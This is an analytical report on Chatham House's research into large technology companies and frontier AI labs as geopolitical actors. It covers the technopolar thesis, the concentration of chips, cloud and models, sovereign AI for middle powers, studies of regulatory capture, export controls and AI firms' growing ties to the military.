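# Chatham House on large technology companies as geopolitical actors in AI

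## In what sense does Chatham House treat technology companies as geopolitical actors?

Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, is a policy institute in London that publishes research on international relations. In 2024 it began a series of publications on artificial intelligence. A recurring question in the series is how much power the companies that build and host AI hold in world affairs, and how much states keep. These companies include Big Tech, the few very large firms such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft that own widely used platforms and cloud services. They also include the frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models.

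Several parts of the institute write on the subject. The Digital Society Initiative produced the earliest of the main texts, *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, June 2024), a collection of nine essays. Alex Krasodomski edited it and wrote the introduction, and Bronwen Maddox, the institute's director, wrote the foreword. Most of the other contributors work outside the institute, including a Swiss ambassador, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute and two Google employees. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, February 2026) examines the position of countries that cannot match the US and China. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Katja Bego, April 2026), from the International Security Programme, examines the ties between AI companies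 and armed forces. The institute also publishes short commentaries between these papers. Its *Annual review 2025/26* (Chatham House, 2026) lists AI among the subjects of its Global Governance and Security Centre.

Both the 2024 collection and Bego's paper carry a notice that Chatham House "does not express opinions of its own". Strictly speaking, then, the institute has no view of technology companies, though its authors hold differing views.

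Technology companies help fund Chatham House's work. In the acknowledgments to the 2024 collection, Krasodomski says Google Search's support for the institute's global technology work made the publication possible. Bego thanks the AI Collaborative at the Howard Baker Forum. The institute's list of *Corporate members*, updated in July 2026, includes Apple among its partners, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA and TikTok among its major corporate members, and Cisco in the standard tier. Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it. The list gives membership tiers but not the amounts paid. Government bodies are also paying members, including the British foreign and defence ministries and the European Commission. According to the institute's *Corporate membership* page, major members get regular briefings on geopolitical risk under the Chatham House Rule, along with private discussions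 and dinners.

Some of the technology companies whose power Chatham House studies also pay the institute for access. None of this shows that a funder shaped a text, and Maddox's foreword is unflattering to the industry that helped pay for the volume.

### The argument of the 2024 foreword

Maddox opens with the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, used the occasion to interview Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and owns the social network X. Maddox notes that the elected leader of a G7 country was the one asking a businessman questions. She reads this as a sign of a wider shift, in which heads of government go to heads of technology companies for solutions.

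This is weak evidence, because Sunak chose the format and an interview does not show that Musk could make the British government do anything. Maddox uses it to introduce a theory that Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman set out in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2023. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, one of the companies the theory treats as powerful. They called the world "technopolar", a play on "bipolar" and "multipolar", which describe a world with two or several great powers. The word implies that companies are now among those powers. In Maddox's summary, power used to rest on control of capital, territory and borders, and it now also rests on control of computing capacity, algorithms and data. Whoever controls these shapes how ordinary people deal with the world, as well as labour markets and relations between states.

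Her main example is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's SpaceX. It became critical to Ukraine's resistance in 2022 and 2023, and because a private company provided it, nobody was sure who had the final say over its use. Csernatoni (2025) writes in *Corporate Geopolitics*, a commentary for the think tank Carnegie Europe, that Musk supplied the service within days of the Russian invasion, while Ukraine was under cyberattack, but months later declined to provide it for a Ukrainian drone mission. For Csernatoni, the refusal also raises the question of whether the US government can compel a private firm to give military support in wartime. Starlink is a communications network, not an AI system, so the case bears on AI only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable where a government runs essential services on a foreign company's models or cloud and has no substitute ready.

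Maddox also sees technology companies shaping everyday norms. Billions of people use platforms and software under terms of service that companies write, and those terms determine much of what privacy, access to information and free expression mean in practice. She sees an ordinary commercial reason for this, which is that a firm that sells everywhere finds a single set of rules cheaper than adapting to local laws, languages and values.

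Krasodomski goes further in his introduction, arguing that institutions need time to absorb a new technology and that governance usually comes after the fact. He concludes that decisions in corporate boardrooms "often precede and have more weight than" decisions in parliaments, ministries and regulatory agencies. It is easy to accept that boardrooms decide earlier, since a company can release a product in the time a legislature takes to schedule a hearing. But Krasodomski offers no measure to show that their decisions have more weight, and a law passed later can still overturn a company's product decision.

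But Maddox also writes that the story of technology companies' power leaves out critical ways in which states still shape what those companies can do. Indian authorities frequently shut down internet access to head off unrest, and India increasingly influences how networks such as X censor posts. China has long worked to loosen the Western hold on the internet's architecture and to influence global standards for digital governance. The Biden administration's export controls affected where the industry builds factories and develops advanced chips. She adds that in some countries no technology company is wholly separate from the state.

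Her own position is milder than the theory she borrows. She writes that state power and technology power "interact, and have long done so", and she sees governments' weakness as largely a lack of competence, which they can correct. Officials tend to join discussions too late, or with too few qualified staff for companies to treat them as equals. She cites the economist Mariana Mazzucato's remark that governments must learn to row the boat if they want to steer it, and concludes that states need to learn to build technology themselves.

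The 2026 papers differ from the foreword, which describes companies as holding power over states. Varela Sandoval and colleagues take the country as their unit of analysis. In the introduction on the Chatham House website, they define middle powers as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still want to influence its development, use and governance. They worry about dependence on those two states as much as on any firm. Bego describes companies that are moving towards governments but also have a good deal to fear from them. She uses the term "patriotic tech" for the process by which commercial AI firms become part of national security and defence, and she cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a sign of the risk to the firms. She advises companies to set up permanent teams for geopolitical risk and to rehearse the sudden loss of a market.

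### Control, rule-making and negotiation

Maddox's examples mix three things that a company may do. It may control something a state needs, as SpaceX did in Ukraine. It may set rules that apply across borders, as platforms do through their terms of service. Or it may negotiate with governments as a party in its own right, a standing the Musk interview seemed to confer. A company can do one of these without the others. Control of a vital service gives a company leverage until the state finds a substitute, even if nobody invites the company to talks. Legislatures can override terms of service, and a company may be invited to a summit mainly as a courtesy.

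The evidence for testing the claim comes from outside Chatham House. The most systematic attempt is by two Stanford researchers, Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, a paper for a conference on AI, ethics and society. They define power as the ability of a state or an AI firm to influence, constrain or enable the other's actions and autonomy. They then sort the relations between the two into four modes:

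- corporate action that undermines state power
- state action that undermines corporate power
- corporate action that reinforces state power
- state action that reinforces corporate power

Each mode can work by political, economic or technical means, and each gets one case study.

Singh and Reuel use Meta as their example of a company that undermines states. Russia used Meta's platforms to interfere in the 2016 US presidential election, and the recommendation algorithms helped spread false material. But the actor in this case was largely Russia, with Meta supplying the channel. Singh and Reuel concede that they cannot tell whether such companies weaken states on purpose or serve as neutral intermediaries for others. Russia also had the upper hand in 2022, when it banned Facebook and Instagram, where Ukrainian and dissenting voices had been reaching Russian users.

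Their example of the opposite direction is the European Union, whose Digital Services Act puts the strictest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users a month in the EU. These services must explain their decisions to remove content, let users challenge those decisions through out-of-court settlement, and submit to outside audits. They can be fined up to 6% of annual turnover. The law bears on Maddox's point about terms of service because platforms still write their own rules, but in Europe they have to justify them to users and auditors.

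DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is the example of a firm that strengthens its state. Chinese law requires its models' outputs to align with "core socialist values", so the models censor discussion of subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Singh and Reuel cite reports that Chinese government services and surveillance systems already use the models. The last case is the United States under Donald Trump's second administration, which repealed Joe Biden's order on AI safety. It also backed Stargate, a partnership that includes OpenAI and aims to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure by 2029.

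No company in these four cases defeats a state by its own decision. In two cases governments set the terms, in one a company serves its government, and in one a foreign government exploits a company's platform. This is only limited evidence against the strong form of the technopolar thesis. Singh and Reuel picked one case to illustrate each mode, so the cases cannot show how common each mode is. They acknowledge that they have no quantitative measure of power, and they look mainly at the United States, China and the EU, the governments best able to resist. Starlink in Ukraine remains the better example of a company's own choice constraining a state, and Ukraine was a smaller state, at war, with no ready alternative.

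Other scholars whom Singh and Reuel review also stop short of saying that companies will replace states. No AI firm has a private army or collects taxes, as the East India Company once did. Susana Coroado, writing in 2023 on the EU's platform law, argued that Big Tech does not necessarily seek to use its economic power to replace political power, and may be unable to. She worried that such wealth lets firms capture or ignore political institutions. Csernatoni describes a hybrid form of sovereignty in which states still legislate but often govern through corporate intermediaries. She adds that China's crackdown on the technology group Alibaba signalled that no company there can rival the Communist Party.

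### Two events of November 2026

The clearest recent case of companies acting as parties to an international text is the Paris Call on AI safety and security, signed by six countries and ten companies. France and Canada both published it on 9 November 2026, in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). It followed talks in Paris and online with about 50 participants. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that heads of government took part alongside researchers and the leaders of major AI labs. In the Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories state that no actor, "be it a State, a company or an international organization", can manage all the risks alone. Listing companies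 alongside states in this way is close to what Bremmer and Suleyman described.

Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral were among the signatories and that they promised shutdown mechanisms. They also accepted outside testing, but only "where appropriate", and the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked enforcement power. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Three large American companies thus joined an international declaration that their own government stayed out of. This shows real diplomatic standing, though the declaration committed them to little.

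Ten days later the US government took a much stronger measure. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Earlier controls covered shipments of chips to China, and Chinese labs had got round them by renting time on Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. It is not yet clear how much the new rule will hold them back. DeepSeek released a model comparable with OpenAI's leading ones in January 2025 despite the controls then in force. But in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, *The Business Times* (November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases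 to double, to a year or more, if it entirely loses access to chips in data centres abroad.

The rule applies to the companies with the strongest claim to control something that states need. Nvidia and the big American cloud providers control the chips and data centres that AI runs on, but Washington can still bar them from serving certain customers, even in third countries. Few other governments have comparable power over them. For a middle power, depending on the company that runs its AI services also means depending on the government that licenses the company's chips, and it has little say over either.

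## How concentrated are compute, data and frontier models, and will it last?

Washington's power over chip and cloud companies matters less to a country that can get chips, cloud services and models elsewhere. Varela Sandoval and colleagues ask how far middle powers can do that. They define "sovereign AI" as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. They conclude that full self-sufficiency is impossible even for the United States and China.

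Chatham House reviewed national strategies, policy documents, company updates, scientific reports and news. To choose a varied sample of countries, it used the 2024 Global AI Index, which ranks 83 countries on implementation, innovation and investment. It also looked for countries with a national AI plan and some prospect of regional cooperation, particularly in Europe and Southeast Asia. It checked this research through workshops and informal, anonymous interviews with people building sovereign AI in the EU, Southeast Asia and Britain.

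This method is better at finding out what governments want than at measuring what they have. The 16 middle powers that Varela Sandoval and colleagues compare range from Singapore, third in the index, to Vietnam, 58th, and none is in Africa or Latin America. The rankings are also uncertain. Bego puts Israel seventh on the 2024 index, while Varela Sandoval and colleagues put it ninth.

Governments in the sample want their own AI for national security, economic growth, better public services, a stronger position between the US and China, and models that suit local languages and values. Only the US and China also want to dominate frontier AI. South Korea announced $75 billion for sovereign AI in June 2025, and its lead strategist wants no critical part of the system to depend on a foreign company or government. Most plans are more modest, and many have Nvidia, the American AI chip designer, as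 a partner. It is involved in a Vietnamese research centre, Japanese programmes to speed up adoption, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI language models and a French data-centre campus.

### Who controls each input

Varela Sandoval and colleagues separate AI's technical foundations, such as chips, data and models, from the conditions around them, which include energy, infrastructure, industry, talent and public trust. The table lists some of their figures alongside Bego's and counts of notable models from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, as cited by the policy institute ORF Middle East (2026). GPUs are the processors that do most AI computing.

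| Measure | US | China | UK | EU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2024 | $109.1bn | $9.3bn | $4.5bn | not given | Varela Sandoval and colleagues |
| Share of world venture capital for AI, 2025 | 75% | 5% | 5% | 6% | Bego |
| Share of high-performing GPU clusters, mid-2025 | 75% | 15% | not given | not given | Bego |
| Notable AI models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | not given | 3 (all Europe) | ORF Middle East |

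**Chips.** Many companies can design an advanced chip, but very few can make one. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the British government, estimates in *CST Advice on a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry* that a leading-edge design costs $50–100 million and a factory about $20 billion. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest contract chip manufacturer. ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Varela Sandoval and colleagues think both companies give their home countries bargaining power.

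The Netherlands cannot freely use its position in chipmaking equipment, because US-led export restrictions have covered ASML's most advanced technology since 2019. American rules also reach some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, according to the Brookings think-tank analysis *Middle power AI agency*. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider who owns their digital infrastructure* (2025) describes a Biden-era scheme that sorted countries into three tiers and would have capped chip sales to India, Singapore and Malaysia, even though they are friendly to the US. The Trump administration was reportedly planning to ease it.

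China has tried harder than anyone to escape this dependence. It remains several generations behind in advanced lithography, according to the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026), and has no domestic alternative to ASML's technology. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese project to build a comparable lithography machine had made technical breakthroughs, but Bego thinks such reports may overstate the progress.

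**Data.** Shares of data are harder to measure. Varela Sandoval and colleagues list data among the inputs that the two superpowers dominate, and both have huge home markets of users. A large population alone does not give a country the same advantage. Indonesia has more than 280 million people, but gaps in skills and literacy limit how many of them use AI. Smaller countries can draw on text in local languages. Spain's Alia models cover Catalan, Valencian, Galician and Basque, and Singapore's SEA-LION covers Southeast Asian languages. Training and running such models still takes chips and data centres, which a country may have to get from foreign suppliers even if it owns the text.

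**Models.** A country that uses a proprietary model depends on the company that runs it, which can change the terms or withdraw the service. Developers of open-weight models publish the learned parameters, so others can run and adapt the models on their own machines. Varela Sandoval and colleagues think relying on foreign open models is significantly better than relying on proprietary ones, but warn that using DeepSeek's or Meta's models may still leave a country dependent.

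**Cloud.** They expect the American cloud market to generate $467 billion in annual revenue by 2028, with close to two-thirds, or roughly $300 billion, going to Microsoft, Google and Amazon. These companies are hyperscalers, which run cloud data centres at very large scale. The forecast does not give their share of the world market. Bego reports that the same three companies hold around 70% of the European cloud storage market. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* says the US and China have more than 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, which is consistent with the GPU shares in the table.

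Europe's response includes €20 billion for a network of computing centres called AI Factories. Varela Sandoval and colleagues put this at 5% of the $500 billion announced for Stargate. At an illustrative rate of $1.15 to the euro, €20 billion is $23 billion, or 4.6% of the Stargate figure.

The comparison is rough, because $500 billion is what Stargate's backers said they would spend, and by April 2026 Bego was calling the commitment "apparently dormant". Actual spending is a better measure. By Bego's account, the major hyperscalers, in which she includes Meta and Oracle, spent at least $300 billion on AI infrastructure and hardware in 2025. The whole European programme comes to less than 8% of that. The American companies are building some of their infrastructure abroad, but they own much of it regardless of location. Europe is therefore far behind even if Stargate is never completed.

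**Energy.** Varela Sandoval and colleagues see energy as middle powers' greatest potential source of leverage. They think it could plausibly be the main bottleneck by 2030, even for the US. The Gulf states have cheap fossil fuel, and Sweden, Finland and Canada have cold climates that reduce the power needed for cooling. China's installed solar capacity rose from 609 to 887 gigawatts in a year. But cheap electricity only helps a country get a data centre, and the country may still depend on foreign companies for it. Even the UAE, which has both energy and money, depends on Nvidia and OpenAI for its largest data centre.

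**Capital.** American private investment in AI in 2024 was almost 12 times China's and 24 times Britain's. Brookings puts the 2025 figures at about $286 billion for the US and $12.4 billion for China, a ratio of 23 to one. But private investment understates China's total, because the state funds much of the work. Bego cites an estimate of $98 billion for all Chinese AI investment in 2025, about $56 billion of it from government. The remaining $42 billion is more than three times the Brookings figure, so the two estimates must count different things. Counting state money doesn't narrow the gap in the same way for the middle powers, whose start-ups often have to look to American investors for large sums.

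**Talent.** Skilled workers can move, and lately not all of them have moved to the US. Varela Sandoval and colleagues write that layoffs and tighter visa rules threaten the US supply of foreign specialists, while Shenzhen offers AI professionals free housing. Bego reports that in 2026, for the first time, more tech workers are leaving the US for Europe than moving the other way. Middle powers often train good researchers and then lose them to better pay. A country short of engineers also struggles to deploy and govern the systems it buys.

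### How market share becomes leverage

A large market share brings a company revenue, and it also gives the company's home government leverage when customers cannot easily leave and the law lets officials direct the company.

The clearest legal example is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which allows American authorities to compel companies with headquarters in the US to hand over data, whether they store it at home or abroad. American authorities could therefore order Microsoft to hand over a foreign ministry's files even if they are kept in a data centre in the ministry's own country. Three American companies hold most of the European market, so Washington has few firms to approach. In a November 2025 white paper, the Canadian government warned that such claims by another jurisdiction put the country's data sovereignty at risk. China also requires companies that store data in its territory to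 give the state access. This evidence doesn't show how often American authorities use the power against allies, but a government deciding where to keep sensitive records has to consider what the law permits.

Washington can also cut off customers' access to a company's services. In early 2025, as Bego recounts, the Trump administration threatened Ukraine's access to Starlink and briefly had the satellite company Maxar withhold images to win a minerals deal. In June 2026, according to Brookings, an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the controls.

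The harm from such an interruption depends on how fast a customer can switch suppliers. Varela Sandoval and colleagues write that vendor lock-in, where leaving a supplier has become too costly, can build up unnoticed. An agency connects its software to one provider's interfaces, stores files in that provider's formats and trains its staff on those tools. Each step is convenient, but together they make switching slow and expensive.

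Rich companies can also buy a country's future competitors. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million. Varela Sandoval and colleagues now call the sale a major strategic loss, though many at the time took it as a vote of confidence in British AI. They link it to a steady flow of AI specialists to the US and, within Britain, out of the universities. If Britain had blocked the sale, DeepMind might have stayed British but fallen behind, because a frontier lab needs a great deal of money and compute, and private investors put only $4.5 billion into all of British AI even in 2024. Still, the sale gave an American company control of the country's best-known AI lab, and that would be hard to reverse.

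### Bego's case for a wider spread

Bego accepts that the US and China are firmly ahead. She expects fear of dependence to make other governments spend heavily on alternatives and thinks the result could be a "multipolar" AI market, with several competing centres.

Defence budgets are one source of money. The EU spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly double the figure of a decade earlier, and venture-backed investment there in dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military applications, grew by around 80% in a year. Cold War defence contracts funded Silicon Valley's early growth, and Bego points to South Korea and Israel as smaller countries whose technology industries have gained from close ties with their armed forces. Military orders could likewise support European engineers and start-ups until they find civilian customers. But defence-technology investment in the US is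 still about three times that of the European NATO countries combined, and expertise in drones does not mean a country can build a frontier model.

Bego also expects more buyers to pay a "sovereignty premium", accepting a higher price or a less mature product from a supplier they trust. Orders for the European satellite operator Eutelsat grew in 2025 even though Starlink had the better network. The Dutch defence ministry is building its own cloud for classified data, and the French government is replacing American video-conferencing services. In a March 2026 poll, 86% of Europeans thought it plausible that Washington would suddenly restrict their access to critical technology. Bego does not expect a quick break from American technology, and says some military dependencies may take more than a decade to replace.

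A fall in AI valuations could also help the followers. Companies are building data centres well before they have the revenue to pay for them, and Deutsche Bank estimated that the major AI companies would have to make up a shortfall of about $800 billion by 2028. If investors lost patience, funding for frontier models would shrink and interest in cheap open ones would grow. Countries that had built little could then hire laid-off engineers and buy unused computing capacity at a discount, as happened with other assets after the dot-com crash.

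Bego gives several reasons why this might not happen. The strongest companies could buy up the bargains themselves, and governments might rescue firms they consider strategically important. GPUs also lose value quickly, so a glut of them would be worth less to latecomers than the infrastructure left over from the dot-com years. A crash could therefore leave the industry more concentrated than before, and Bego gives no firm reason to expect one outcome over the other.

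Bego's forecast depends on dividing the AI race into three. The frontier race is to build the most capable systems, the diffusion race is to spread AI through the economy, and the application race is to find uses for it. Most American infrastructure spending supports the frontier race. Bego thinks China and smaller countries are better placed in the other two, where a "good enough" model may suffice. This seems right for a tax office or a clinic, but it is less convincing in cybersecurity, where an attacker with a better model may defeat a defender with an adequate one.

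She assumes relatively steady technical progress over a fairly short period. She also leaves out artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches human reasoning, because experts disagree about what it would mean, she considers it hypothetical and at least several years away, and the upheaval could be so great. This keeps the paper manageable, but it also favours her conclusion. If followers stay six months behind the leaders and the pace of progress doubles, the gap in capability doubles too. If a leading lab could also use its best models to speed up its own research, the delay might grow. Varela Sandoval and colleagues also decline to say which scenario for general intelligence is most likely, so neither paper tests its advice against a sudden jump at the frontier.

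### The evidence by late 2026

Bego cited projections that the hyperscalers could spend $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and Brookings now puts the year's capital spending above that. A crash that would help the latecomers she describes may still come, but so far the leaders have kept adding capacity.

Her argument about cheap open models has held up better. In *The Great AI Game*, oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, argues that advanced AI stays within reach of second-tier states mainly because open models repeatedly close the gap to the frontier within months, though only "for now". Open models also protect against the kind of order that stopped Anthropic's service in June, because a government can keep running a downloaded model on its own machines. However, it cannot make the developer publish the next version. The open models that the Chatham House paper discusses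 most come from DeepSeek and Meta, so many more countries can use a strong model than can build one.

Analysts disagree about how much the concentration of chips still matters. Chatham House's commentary *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow China, partly because of smuggling and partly because AI capability depends less on hardware than it used to. Bego cites a contrary analysis in which the gap in computing resources between Chinese companies and those of the US and its allies will only increase. Both could be right if Chinese labs keep getting more from each chip while having far fewer of them. That situation would suit a country that wants to run good models better than one that wants to train the best.

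The European Union is considering whether to place special duties on the two largest cloud computing suppliers, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. Its Digital Markets Act imposes these duties on "gatekeepers", companies that stand between businesses and their customers. On 18 November 2025, the European Commission announced inquiries into whether the two services qualify, and a third into how well the act works for cloud services (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2025). On 25 June 2026, it told both companies it had preliminarily concluded that they do (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Neither service meets the act's numerical thresholds, but the Commission considers both important gateways for European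 businesses.

Amazon objected that the designation could deter investment and innovation in Europe (ITPro, *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks 'deterring European investment and innovation'*). In early October the decision was still a draft, which the Commission planned to adopt in November (Stan, 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*). If designation makes it easier for customers to change supplier, European providers will have a better chance. But Amazon and Microsoft will still have their headquarters in the US, so data that Europeans keep with them will remain subject to the CLOUD Act.

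## How do AI companies influence regulation and governments?

Amazon's objection to the EU's cloud decision is an example of the most visible kind of corporate influence, where a company publicly argues against a proposed rule. The Chatham House paper expresses more concern about an earlier stage, when officials are still working out what a technology does and have to ask the people who build it. It also raises concerns about national security, where governments are coming to rely on AI companies and the companies on government contracts.

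### Advice from the companies under regulation

The frontier labs have dominated the technical development of AI, and large technology firms say they are eager to help regulate it. Krasodomski and colleagues see a moral hazard in giving private firms a leading role in governing the technologies they create and sell. Moral hazard means that someone takes more risk because others will bear part of any loss. The term fits a lab that argues for a lenient rule, profits from a faster release and leaves the public with most of any harm. Firms also have a conflict of interest even when they act in good faith, since people who have spent years on a product may underrate its dangers.

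The imbalance of knowledge may be harder to correct, as Elliot Jones, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, discusses in his essay on a possible international research body for AI. Such a body would probably not control the most capable models, so it would depend on commercial labs for information about data, design and engineering that they would rather keep secret. Even if a lab published a safety concern, outsiders would learn of it late. The gap would widen if the best systems were elsewhere, because some researchers would find public work less attractive. Jones notes that in aerospace, by contrast, safety rules require companies to share information.

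By 2024 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised to give selected researchers access to their models for safety work and independent evaluation. Jones was unsure how much these promises would mean without "hard regulatory requirements". A company that makes a voluntary promise can usually decide how much access to give, and can withdraw that access when a competitor is about to release something better.

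The United States still relies on this approach. According to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026), the White House has a voluntary framework that can give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models, but the country has no mandatory national framework for AI companies. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it has legal force only in the EU. Jones's doubt therefore still applies in the United States, where most of the leading labs are based.

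### The case for industry participation

In the collection's last essay, Mira Lane and Stacey King, who both work at Google, defend a role for companies. According to the author notes, Lane is senior director and founder of Google's Envisioning Studio, and King is a director of trust strategy who develops strategies for responding to new regulations.

Lane and King write that leaving critical decisions solely to developers "is not an option", but that nobody can govern AI without understanding it. They want governments and companies to start with existing laws on privacy, intellectual property, discrimination and competition. Where those laws fall short, they say regulators should work with technical standards bodies to check whether proposed rules can work in practice. They also call for wider access to computing power, public datasets and training, so that academics, open-source developers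 and non-governmental organisations can take part.

Their practical point is sound, because a regulator who demands a test that nobody knows how to run will get paperwork but little safety. Engineers at the labs are well placed to warn of this in advance. Wider access to computing power would also help the companies' critics, including Google's.

The essay is weaker on conflicts of interest. Lane and King write about finding a common path, but they don't explain who should decide when a safety rule would delay a profitable product. Starting with existing laws also suits a company that wants few new ones. Lane and King also want companies to be able to share details of their training data without risking their intellectual property, which could leave each company to judge how much it can safely reveal.

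Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that in 2023 and 2024 his company thought AI might one day help make biological weapons or behave dangerously on its own, but could not tell what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Laws written too early might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore favoured transparency rules at that stage, which would require developers to make disclosures.

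This is a reasonable argument for a legal duty, which goes further than a voluntary promise. But disclosure is one of the lighter duties a government could impose, and the labs had much of the evidence on whether better tests were available. A legislator could not easily check whether the advice was right or merely convenient for the labs, which is the imbalance Jones describes.

Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, a comment published in September, argues that Anthropic's warning about the danger of AI deserves to be taken seriously but should not become cover for entrenching American labs or escalating rivalry with Beijing. A warning could entrench the leading labs if governments responded with requirements that only the richest companies could afford to meet. It could escalate the rivalry if officials concluded that the safest course was for American companies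 to develop powerful AI first.

A warning can be useful to a company and still be true. That same month, an Anthropic researcher resigned, saying that the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Associated Press). Someone who quits a lab has less obvious reason to protect its market position.

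### Attempts to measure capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. To study how this works in AI, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 policy experts. They identified several channels, including agenda-setting, which influences the problems officials choose to work on, and information management, which influences what officials know. Companies may also shape academic research and news coverage, or benefit from officials' deference to high-status people. Most of these channels are legal, and none requires a bribe or a meeting. The interviews help explain how influence might work, but 17 people's impressions cannot establish how often it succeeds.

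In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to count cases of regulatory capture. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news stories. They used these discussions and earlier research on industries such as tobacco and oil to list 27 mechanisms of capture. The mechanisms fall into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence on knowledge and public debate.

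They then applied the list to 100 news articles from two sources. They drew 25 at random from a set of 100 that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 came from a Google News search covering the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The search returned 24,629 results, from which they kept only Reuters stories whose titles contained words such as "openai", "musk", "antitrust" or "regulat". They discarded irrelevant stories by hand and sampled from the 181 that remained.

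Two members of the team read each article separately and noted which mechanisms it reported. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They discussed their differences and dropped cases on which they could not agree. One dropped case was a partnership between the French lab Mistral and the German defence company Helsing, in which only one reader saw economic coercion of a government.

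The final count was 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the 100 articles.

| | Articles from the researchers' forum | Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | 25 | 75 |
| Instances of capture mechanisms | 79 | 170 |
| Articles with no mechanism | 0 | 11 |
| Articles that report lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that report a "revolving door" | 24% | 5% |

A revolving door means that people move between public office and the companies it regulates. Of the ten cases, six were in the US, three in Britain and one in France. Almost half of all the articles also contained an argument used to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

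The figure of 89 articles in 100 does not measure how common capture is, because the researchers chose the forum articles for their relevance to the subject and the search terms favoured stories about powerful companies and regulators. The gap in the lobbying figures, 40% against 3%, shows how much the result depends on the source. Reuters' lower figure could also be an undercount, since it may report few private conversations with officials because few become public.

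Some of the categories are also very broad. Disregard for existing law counts as a mechanism of capture, so a story about a company accused of breaking privacy rules may add to the total even if the regulator is pursuing the case vigorously. Another category covers the argument that regulators should wait until a technology matures. Amodei's case against early legislation is close to that argument, and the coding cannot distinguish a self-serving argument from a correct one.

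Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study is descriptive and does not measure the extent of capture or link any mechanism to a regulatory outcome. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, a stronger conclusion than the count can support. Their list is more useful as a guide to what to investigate.

Comparing successive drafts of a rule with what companies had asked for would give better evidence of their influence. Birhane and colleagues cite one such case, the EU AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models. Industry took part in the drafting, and critics say that each version was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. This is consistent with regulatory capture, but it could also reflect governments' own fear of falling behind. Officials in the US and Europe often have their own reasons for wanting the companies to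 succeed, and national security is among the strongest.

### Patriotic tech

In 2018 Google's parent company, Alphabet, limited its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to speed up military use of AI, after employees protested. By 2026 several large American technology companies were taking part openly. Bego uses this change to illustrate the trend she calls "patriotic tech".

She cites an estimate that the Pentagon signed contracts worth $53 billion with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022, or about $10.6 billion a year. In 2025 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each made deals to bring their AI into the US military. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a secure platform meant to give its 3 million staff access to generative AI, including models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

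The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that five older arms makers, including Lockheed Martin and Boeing, still receive about a third of the Pentagon's annual contract obligations together. But AI companies may be more important than their contract dollars suggest if military staff come to use their models for everyday work.

Bego attributes the change to high defence budgets, the prestige of military work, and the US government's efforts to court Silicon Valley. Those efforts began in the 2010s, because officials of both parties feared that China was making better use of its own technology companies. She also sees an ideological motive under the current administration. Some executives now present their companies as defenders of American power, and the data-analysis company Palantir argued in a 2026 manifesto that Silicon Valley's engineers have a duty to take part in national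 defence.

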